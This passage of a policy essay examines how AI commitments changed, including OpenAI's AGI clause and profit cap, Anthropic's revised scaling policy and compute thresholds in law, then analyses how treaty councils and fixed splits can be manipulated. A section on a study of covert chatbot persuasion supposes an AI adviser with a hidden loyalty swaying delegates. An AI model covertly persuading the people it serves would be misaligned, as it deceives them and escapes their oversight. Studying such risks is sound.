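The auction also matters, because it gave sellers a reason to regard a fixed price as legitimate. A and B would negotiate without rival partners to show what a fair price was. Their position is closer to the versions of the experiment without competition, in which fixed terms lost much of their advantage. An even split might be accepted because it is even, but the experiment did not test that. Its rigid contracts gave buyers nearly five times as much as sellers whenever trade went ahead.

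## What happened to AI commitments when circumstances changed

Companies and legislatures can usually rewrite their commitments, unlike the students in the Zurich experiment, who could not rewrite their contracts after learning what the product would cost to make. Since 2019, the makers of several AI commitments have faced circumstances they did not plan for. OpenAI limited what its investors could earn and what Microsoft could use, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became too dangerous, and lawmakers wrote rules that depend on how much computing power is used to train a model.

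### OpenAI's profit cap and AGI clause

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. Like the Windfall Clause, the cap fixed an outcome that would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful.

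Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Willison (2026) traces the terms from that point in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, so the deal excluded AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built such a system, which gave OpenAI control over the decision that would end Microsoft's rights.

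The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is open to dispute, including over which work counts and who measures performance. In December 2024, according to Willison, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to use a financial definition instead. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

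This tied the AGI clause to the profit cap and changed what the clause measured. A system that could do most human work might earn far less than $100 billion if rivals sold something similar cheaply, while a popular product might earn that much without being AGI. The figure was also less objective than it looks, because OpenAI only needed to have systems capable of earning the money, and someone would have had to forecast whether they could.

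On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI, because a verified declaration would end its revenue sharing with Microsoft. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. But the agreement also made AGI matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

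The panel could check a declaration of AGI but could not start the process itself. Willison's history records no declaration by OpenAI and no ruling by the panel. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed. On 27 April, just under six months after announcing the panel, they published new terms that left it with nothing to decide. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.

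Both companies dropped the panel procedure for resolving disagreements about what AGI is, and kept a percentage and two dates, which they could plan around without agreeing on a definition. It is impossible to say whether the panel would have worked, since nobody ever brought it a case.

OpenAI had already removed the profit cap in October 2025, when it reorganised and gave its investors ordinary shares. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and a warrant for more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. In May 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had told employees that the cap made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

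To see what the nonprofit gave up, suppose investors put 10 units into a company, their returns are capped at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit owns the rest. For simplicity, this example leaves out employees, later investors, and the warrant.

| Total the company earns | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 500 units | 0 | 130 |
| 1,351 units | 351 | 351 |
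| 10,000 units | 9,000 | 2,600 |

The nonprofit does better with the stake after a modest success, but much better with the cap after an enormous one. Altman's argument is a reason a cap might be unnecessary if many companies compete, but not a reason to remove it if OpenAI wins everything, which is the case the cap was for. The parties could have kept a cap that applied only if one company became dominant, though they would have needed a test for dominance.

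OpenAI could not make this change entirely on its own terms, because the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee the assets of charities and could have gone to court. While they were reviewing the reorganisation, OpenAI abandoned an earlier plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit lost its claim to everything above the cap but kept the power to appoint the company's directors. This procedural commitment survived partly because the attorneys general had the authority to insist on it.

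### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic could change its Responsible Scaling Policy without another party's agreement, whereas OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to change the AGI clause. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 as a promise to the public "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, in the words of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If a model crossed a capability threshold, for example by being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or pause. The policy described the safeguards for the next generation or two in fair detail but left the later ones largely undefined.

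Anthropic's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but it did not need the trust's consent. The trust appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust anyway.

The first revisions were small. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its policy page that it had completed one round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers those safeguards had to stop. Both changes may have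 been sensible, but Anthropic judged that for itself, at about the time the original rules became burdensome.

The large revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed the pledge to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out by the time they finished.
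- **The political climate.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act. Instead, the policy debate had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The strictest security standard described by RAND, an American research institute, aims to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considered it "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

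Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It could have kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

Before then, the old policy had led Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. The rules worked while they required only what Anthropic could do alone at a reasonable cost, and the company rewrote them before they required more than that.

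#### Whether the pledge ever bound the company

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version at Anthropic, has defended it as correcting design flaws in the first attempt. He says he expected the policy to change fundamentally because nobody had written one like it before, and that he would never have agreed that only the details could change. He also says that conditional pledges were meant to build consensus for regulation, not to make one company stop alone, and that public support for slowing AI fell well short of what he had hoped. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he had already suggested that companies include escape clauses in case a rival without such commitments came close to building a more capable model.

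Critics replied that this was not how people at Anthropic had described the policy. By one critic's account, employees said more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. If the pledge depended on what competitors did, Anthropic could have written that in 2023. Some people say they relied on the pledge when choosing jobs, although Karnofsky has seen few specific examples. The critics' main point is that a company that can rewrite its promise at any time will pause only if its leaders think pausing is a good idea when the moment comes, and they could do that without a promise.

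From 2024, the policy contained a partial escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This partly supports Karnofsky. But the clause covered no other situation, and in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that this one had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky makes a reasonable case that the old pledge had become a bad one to keep, but that does not answer the critics, who say that it never bound the company. Only Anthropic's reputation secured it. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to find dangers, because it would have to stop once it found one.

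In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI says that the overall effect of the change will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

#### What replaced it

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model or is about to build one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. This situation may never occur, since Amodei describes leading American AI companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such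 a model has strong safety measures, and it would delay until its own were at least as good. This situation depends on what the whole industry does.

The rest of the new policy is mostly procedure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. Anthropic has kept changing the rules, from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

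| Rule for Risk Reports | Version 3.0 (February) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the unredacted report | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
| Who criticises the draft internally | Separate reviewers | Staff, with no requirement that they be separate |
| Who chooses outside reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting its board and the trust | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |
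| Whether the trust can demand an outside review | No such power | Yes |
| Redactions in the public report | Anthropic aims to minimise them | Anthropic must also disclose each one |
| Cut-off date for the models covered | Publication | Up to 30 days earlier |

The revisions gave the trust more power and the public a little more information, but fewer employees can now check the unredacted report. Anthropic says it made the last change because the company has grown and some of the material is sensitive. Employees who see the unredacted report are one of the policy's safeguards, because they can object if the public version leaves out something important.

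Other procedures carried over into the latest version. An officer is responsible for carrying out the policy, staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic must publish every amendment by the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer that filed every report on time could pass even if it trained a model it should not have trained.

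The procedures have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic had said in advance that it would judge success by comparing the system with the people it pays to find such flaws.

#### Crossing a threshold without a pledge

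The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would cross it if AI capabilities improved at twice the earlier rate, or if Anthropic expected them to, and automation was a plausible cause. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that the overall rate has to rise. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools doubled it again. The pace would be unchanged, so Anthropic would not cross the threshold, even though half the progress depended on AI.

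Anthropic's next Risk Report was based on its models as of 15 July, a week after that version took effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the private evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's own figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Such a measurement is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

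On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it had. Zinner points out that this lets the company act before slow evidence arrives, but that outsiders cannot see the forecasts behind the decision.

Under the 2025 policy, a similar finding would have required stronger safeguards before Anthropic could train or deploy such models. Under the new policy, such a finding leads to an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report and to planned measures such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for threats. The new policy also lists much stronger protections for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally.

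The company then slowed down anyway. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

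In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls these steps voluntary and unilateral and hopes to formalise them over time. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page but still listed version 3.4, which contains no waiting period, as the current policy. In February, Anthropic had given up a pledge to pause, but it still paused some of its work in November. The delay may reduce risk as much as one made under a pledge would have, but a rival deciding in September whether to slow down too could not have counted on it.

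### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators who wanted a trigger less open to argument than "AGI" or "dangerous" chose compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can work out this number before the model exists. President Biden used a threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

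California adopted the same number in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a safety report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, or face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

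This last duty partly answers the complaint about Anthropic's pledge, because the state can enforce a company's own promises. The company can still rewrite them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than in the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

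The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate an equally capable model below the threshold, including after a panel of scientists issues a warning.

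A fixed compute threshold can stop tracking capability, because developers learn to get more from each operation. Anthropic's policy includes an example of ordinary progress in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and would fall below the European threshold soon after. If efficiency grew ninefold a year, as it might under the doubled progress that Anthropic now expects, the model would reach the European threshold in about 13 months. A compute threshold would become outdated fastest during an intelligence explosion.

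Both laws provide for updates. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

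The European arrangement should therefore adapt faster, and the Commission can designate individual models without waiting for a new threshold. But this power gives officials discretion, so a company just below the threshold in Europe has to consider how they might judge its model, whereas in California it would know that the model is exempt. The discretion also gives companies a reason to lobby those officials.

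### What this record implies for a treaty

Those bound by these commitments could usually change them lawfully, alone or with a partner. A treaty between A and B would be different if neither could amend it without the other. The AGI clause is the closest example, and it suggests that requiring both parties' consent protects only those parties. OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause when that suited them both. OpenAI's charter promises to benefit all of humanity, but humanity was not a party to the contract. Similarly, A and B could agree to abolish a fund for the rest of the world unless someone outside the two governments could stop them, as the attorneys general could in OpenAI's case.

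Treaties would also face the difficulty of defining a trigger. AGI proved hard to define, Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold, and compute is easy to count but becomes a poorer guide to capability as algorithms improve. Making a treaty harder to amend would not have solved these problems. If a treaty set a threshold of 10^26 operations and required unanimity to change it, that threshold might remain in place long after ordinary models could do dangerous things with less compute.

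It is much less clear that fixed outcomes are more fragile than procedures. Anthropic kept its reporting rules and gave up its pledge to pause, but reporting was far less of a burden than a pause would have been. OpenAI and Microsoft did the opposite, keeping the payments and dropping the panel. In each case, the parties gave up the term that had become burdensome or uncertain for them. There is also no way to know what would have happened if Anthropic had been unable to withdraw its pledge. It might have fallen behind less careful companies, or its rivals and the government might have taken the thresholds more seriously because the company would have had to pause.

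None of these companies had won a race when they changed their commitments. They still depended on investors, customers, employees and courts, all of whom could penalize them for breaking a promise. A winner holding 10,000 units would depend on them much less. If a selfish winner could cancel an even split at will, the agreement would be worth no more to A and B beforehand than the race itself, or 100 units each. It would be worth 5,000 units each if cancelling it actually required the loser's consent.

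## How procedures are manipulated, and how fixed outcomes are

A winner that cannot cancel an agreement may still manipulate it without openly breaking a rule. On a council, it can choose the order of votes, change who votes or how much each vote counts, or change the voters' minds. Under a fixed split, it can dispute what counts as a unit, hide some of its units, or, before the measuring date, build up whatever the treaty measures.

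### Choosing the order of votes

Suppose A, B and a third bloc, C, jointly own 9,000 units and have one vote each on how to use them. They can spend the units on energy, spend them on research, or keep them in reserve for later generations.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Energy | Research | Reserve |
| B | Research | Reserve | Energy |
| C | Reserve | Energy | Research |

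Blocs A and C prefer energy to research, A and B prefer research to a reserve, and B and C prefer a reserve to energy. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the council chooses, two of the three blocs prefer another option. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of votes decides the result.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
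|---|---|---|---|
| Energy or research | Energy | Energy or reserve | Reserve |
| Research or reserve | Research | Research or energy | Energy |
| Energy or reserve | Reserve | Reserve or research | Research |

The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can pick the result. Nurmi (1983) analyses a cycle of the same form in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*. He points out that some parliaments vote this way, and that their procedure hides the cycle because it stops after two of the three possible comparisons.

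A chair who can add options has even more power. Suppose the council starts with a full reserve, and the chair adds a depleted reserve, in which a contractor takes a tenth of the units in fees. Every bloc ranks the depleted reserve just below the full one. The chair first proposes research, which beats the full reserve with the votes of A and B. Energy then beats research with the votes of A and C, and the depleted reserve beats energy with the votes of B and C. After three majority votes, the council has replaced the full reserve with an option that every bloc likes less.

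Extra options can also split a vote. If nine countries each vote for their favourite option, and four choose energy, three a reserve and two research, energy wins. A chair who wants the reserve could add a second energy project that attracts two of the four energy voters, and the reserve would win with three votes.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that such cycles are normal when the options differ in more than one respect. A suitable series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. The theorem requires only that small changes in an option only slightly change how much voters like it, and that no two voters have matching preferences, even over a small range of options. The exception is when one option can beat or tie every other, which is rare.

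When a group votes on how to divide resources, the chair has many opportunities to manipulate the outcome. Suppose blocs A, B and C each start with 3,000 of the 9,000 units, and A sets the agenda. A first proposes 4,400 units for itself, 4,600 for B and nothing for C, and B votes in favour. A then proposes 8,900 for itself, nothing for B and 100 for C. C votes in favour because 100 units are better than none. A has gone from a third of the units to 99% in two votes.

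*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) describes the weaknesses of this plan in general terms. The chair must know what every voter wants, and the voters must choose the option they prefer at each stage without looking ahead. If B foresaw the second proposal, it would reject the first. The chair must also be free to choose the order of the votes. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally put the status quo into the last vote, so a proposal has to beat it to pass. Under that rule, A could do no better than offer B 3,001 units and keep 5,999. A would get about 2,900 units less than under the original plan, but C would still get nothing.

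Feld and his co-authors also show that if members' opinions have a clear centre, a chair needs a long and erratic series of votes to move the council far from it. This protects the council less when it is dividing units, because each selfish bloc wants everything for itself and no division comes close to satisfying all three. If a chair could use AI to predict how each delegate would vote, the council might also lose some of the protection it gets from the chair's ignorance.

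### Voting against one's own preferences

A voter who has no control over the agenda can sometimes manipulate the result too. Suppose the council votes first between energy and research, then between the winner and a reserve. A's first choice is energy, its second is research, and its last is the reserve. If everyone votes sincerely, the reserve wins. But if A votes for research in the first round, research wins that round and then beats the reserve.

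Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no significant voting system can rule this out unless it involves chance. Mark Satterthwaite published a proof of the same result in 1975. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the conditions of what is now the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Consider any rule that chooses a single winner from three or more options, leaves nothing to chance and lets voters rank the options however they like. At least one of the following must be true:

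- The same voter always gets their first choice.
- At least one option can never win.
- Some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

The theorem doesn't establish how often such an opportunity will arise, or whether the voter will know enough about the others to notice it. A council also has several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion, each of which involves giving up one of its conditions.

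A council could vote on a single number, such as A's share of the units, and adopt the median proposal, as players did in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues. If each member likes a share less the further it is from their ideal, nobody gains by exaggerating. A member who wants A to have 4,000 units when the median is 5,000 cannot lower the median by proposing zero, because their proposal is already below it. But this protection against exaggeration requires at least three members, and it fails when the council has to settle several connected questions at once.

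Another option is to let a randomly chosen voter decide, which gives nobody a reason to lie. However, if A and B were both selfish and each had an even chance of dividing the 10,000 units, this would recreate the race, and each would value the arrangement at 100 units.

Computer scientists have also looked for voting rules that are too complicated to manipulate. As Conitzer and Walsh explain, one possibility is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular option and transfers its votes. When there are many options, it can be extremely hard for a voter to find a false ranking that produces a better result for them. It would be easy on a council considering four options, since a member has only 24 possible rankings to try.

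### Changing how much each vote counts

A party with enough votes does not need these tactics. In the "Intelsat for AGI" draft, the United States holds 52% of the equity, and companies can buy up to 23% but cannot vote. If only voting equity counts towards a decision, every purchase by a company increases the American share of the vote.

| Percentage points of equity bought by companies | Points that carry votes | American share of the vote |
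|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 52.0% |
| 12 | 88 | 59.1% |
| 22 | 78 | 66.7% |
| 23 | 77 | 67.5% |

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, which the United States would hold alone once companies had bought 22 of the 23 points. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members in good standing, so the 10 points reserved for those countries may carry no votes. In that case, companies would need to buy only 12.

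The United States might not have to break any rule to bring this about. The draft invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join, and most companies of that size are American. The equity is also sold in stages, so if companies rush to buy early, they could leave little for other countries.

On another reading, the two-thirds requirement applies to all the equity, including shares that carry no votes. The United States would then have 52 points out of 100 whoever bought the rest, and would need nearly 15 more. If companies held all 23 points for sale, the other founders' 15 would be just enough, but the 10 points of the countries in good standing would not. Companies' shares would in effect count against every proposal. The draft makes votes proportional to equity, which does not settle which reading is right.

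The ambiguity would matter much less if the treaty text included the summary's requirement for the founders' consent. The United States would then need the consent of five of the other eight founders, however much equity companies bought. Without that requirement, a sale of shares could, on the first reading, let the United States rewrite the treaty alone.

Any formula for allocating votes gives members an incentive to increase whatever it measures. Counting long domestic calls raised the American share in Intelsat, and copying digital minds would raise A's share on a council that allocates votes by population. A and B could avoid this by assigning each member a fixed percentage of the votes, but those percentages may look unfair later.

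### Changing voters' minds

AI could also change how delegates vote by persuading them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared hidden and open persuasion. In the study, 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

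| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from zero. Hidden persuasion failed largely because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks basic income had come up with only a third of the hidden-persuasion group. Even after the researchers added suggested topics and an economics story to the platform, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

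Unlike these voters, delegates to a convention would discuss the disputed subject every day, and MacAskill expects them to use AI systems to help them deliberate, so an AI adviser with a hidden loyalty would not need to wait for the subject to come up. The effect on delegates could still be smaller than 21 points. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans hold firm views on it, and they measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. Delegates would also have colleagues, instructions from home and good reason to distrust a rival's AI.

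The open conversation moved people who had supported basic income about twice as much as people who had opposed it (0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22). If it is also easier to talk delegates out of a proposal than into one, AI persuasion would help whichever power benefits when the council fails to agree. For example, a winner that keeps its 10,000 units by default only has to create enough doubt to prevent a decision.

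### When the fight moves to the rules

All these methods give A and B a reason to argue about the council's rules before it meets. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) describes institutions as "congealed tastes", because they preserve what people wanted when they made the rules. His argument has four steps:

1. Majority rule rarely has a stable winner, because a different majority usually prefers something else.
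2. Results therefore depend on the rules about agendas, committees and votes, as well as on what the voters want.
3. People who can predict which results a rule will produce will judge the rule by those results.
4. The losers will try to change the rules, so the conflict over outcomes becomes a conflict over rules, with the same instability.

Whether each power or each person gets one vote could determine whether B gets 5,000 units or 8,000. Buchanan and Tullock's case for agreeing on rules first therefore holds only to the extent that the parties cannot predict the results.

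In a 1981 reply, the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast accepted that people who disagree about outcomes will also disagree about rules, but pointed out that many institutions last a long time anyway. They gave three reasons. Changing the rules usually takes more than a simple majority. Trying to change them is risky, because those in control may punish anyone who tries and fails. And a new set of rules usually has to beat only the existing set, not every possible alternative, as the US Constitution had to beat only the Articles of Confederation.

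Their reply works well for A and B before the race. If they fail to agree on a council, each faces a gamble worth 100 units. Even a council that gave A only 2,000 would be much better for A, so it has good reason to accept a rule it dislikes. After the race, the same reasoning favours the winner. If A won, it would compare the council with keeping 10,000 units, and B would have little power to punish an attempt to change the rules.

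In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle (2016) argues that a group that governs itself can also disregard its rules. His main example is the US Senate, where ending debate on a change to the standing rules takes two thirds of the senators present. He imagines a majority leader announcing that each election creates a new Senate that is not bound by the old rules. If a simple majority supports the leader, the two-thirds requirement no longer applies. In 2013, 52 senators used a related manoeuvre to let a simple majority end debate on most nominations, although the written rule still required three fifths.

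Shepsle writes that such a group has "no bond to post, no hostage to give". The same would be true of a council controlled by A and B unless something outside the council, such as a shared veto over data centres, penalised breaking the rules.

### How presidents get around term limits

Presidential term limits show how well a clear rule holds when a powerful person wants to escape it. A ban on third terms fixes who may not hold power, so in an agreement about power it is a substantive limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final permitted term was due to end between 2000 and 2018. It found 60 attempts to get around the limit, of which 20 failed.

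| Main method | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Install a stand-in and keep control | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The article's introduction puts the success rate of delayed elections at about two thirds, but its detailed results show that all three attempts succeeded.

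No president in the data ignored the constitution outright. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions to let President Paul Kagame run again. Parliament approved an amendment by more than the required three-quarters majority, and 98.9% of voters supported it in a referendum. Someone who checked only whether Rwanda had followed its amendment procedure would have found little to object to.

Courts did little to stop these attempts. According to *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, only Colombia's constitutional court halted one, by preventing President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Courts helped the president in about 30% of the successful cases. Most failed attempts collapsed because the public resisted. Zambia's President Frederick Chiluba, for example, abandoned an amendment the day before it was due to be introduced in parliament because he realised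 it might lose.

Term limits still held in nearly four cases out of five. Only about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term tried to stay, and about two thirds of those attempts succeeded. All 16 attempts to abolish the limit by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because only very powerful presidents try to remove the limit entirely. A country that had won an AI race would be similarly powerful, and the people it ruled might be less able to resist if AI could replace soldiers and police.

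### Gaming a fixed outcome

Presidents who installed a stand-in or restarted the count left the term limit in place but changed who counted as president or which terms counted. A winner could get around an even split in a similar way. Suppose A, the winner, has 10,000 units and transfers 4,000 to a friendly company that the treaty doesn't cover. A then gives B half of the remaining 6,000, so B gets 3,000 units instead of 5,000. As with a stand-in president, the risk for A is that the company may decide to keep the units.

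Definitions also affect what the parties choose to build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the total battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan. It treated most warships above 10,000 tons as battleships but did not limit the number of cruisers below that size. The three countries then competed to build cruisers close to 10,000 tons. If A and B split only the computing capacity in data centres, each would have a reason to put its next chips elsewhere, such as in robots or satellites.

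The draft treaty for a joint AGI project has several terms that could shift in this way. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived, which starts the five-year countdown to permanent terms. The United States might gain from delay, since it would keep its majority in the meantime. OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar conflict of interest over their AGI clause.

The draft also forbids members to train AI models with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval, but lets the project change that limit. Since changing the limit isn't on the list of major decisions, the United States could apparently do it with its own votes. It could lower the limit until the rule covered a rival's ordinary models. It would still need two thirds of the votes to declare a non-member no longer in good standing.

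#### Hiding assets

The simplest way to cheat on a split is to hide part of what there is to share. Under an even split, A keeps half of each unit it declares and all of each unit it hides without being caught. If the only penalty is losing the hidden units that inspectors find, A gains on average by hiding whenever they find less than half of them. If they find only one in ten, A must lose more than four further units for each one found for honesty to be the better choice. This calculation treats every unit as equally valuable to A, which is reasonable for small amounts.

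A state can conceal a treaty violation for years. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s while secretly expanding its own programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. An efficient training algorithm would be easier to hide than a network of laboratories. A mirror large enough to capture much of the Sun's light would be far harder to hide than either, so an agreement to divide sunlight may be easier to verify than an agreement to divide AI capability.

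Hidden assets would cause the same problem for a council, which can divide only what it knows about. A procedure has an advantage if the assets are discovered later, because the council can meet again and divide them. A fixed split can match this only if it already covers undeclared assets.

#### Building before the baseline date

Some agreements base future shares on what each party holds on a particular date. Suppose A and B agree to divide the 10,000 units in proportion to their holdings at the end of next year. Each has 10 units today, so each would receive 5,000. If A built one more unit before the deadline, it would receive 11/21 of the total, or about 5,238, a gain of about 238 units from building one.

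B has the same incentive. If both doubled their holdings, they would still receive 5,000 units each, but they would have spent resources and perhaps neglected safety. The rush could begin as soon as negotiators mentioned a baseline, before anyone had signed. Setting the baseline at a past date would remove the incentive to build, though the parties might still falsify or dispute old records. An agreement that gives each power 50% needs no baseline, so neither has a reason to rush.

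### Comparing the damage

A party can gain much more by manipulating a council than by cheating on a split. A went from a third of the shared units to 99% in two votes by controlling the agenda. To finish with 99% under an even split, A would have to hide 98% of the units. Each hidden unit would gain A only half a unit and give inspectors another chance to catch it.

A split loses this advantage if it depends on a panel, because A can keep most or all of its units by influencing one ruling, such as whether AGI exists or which units the treaty covers. The safest fixed terms specify each party's share, apply from a known date and cover things that outsiders can count.

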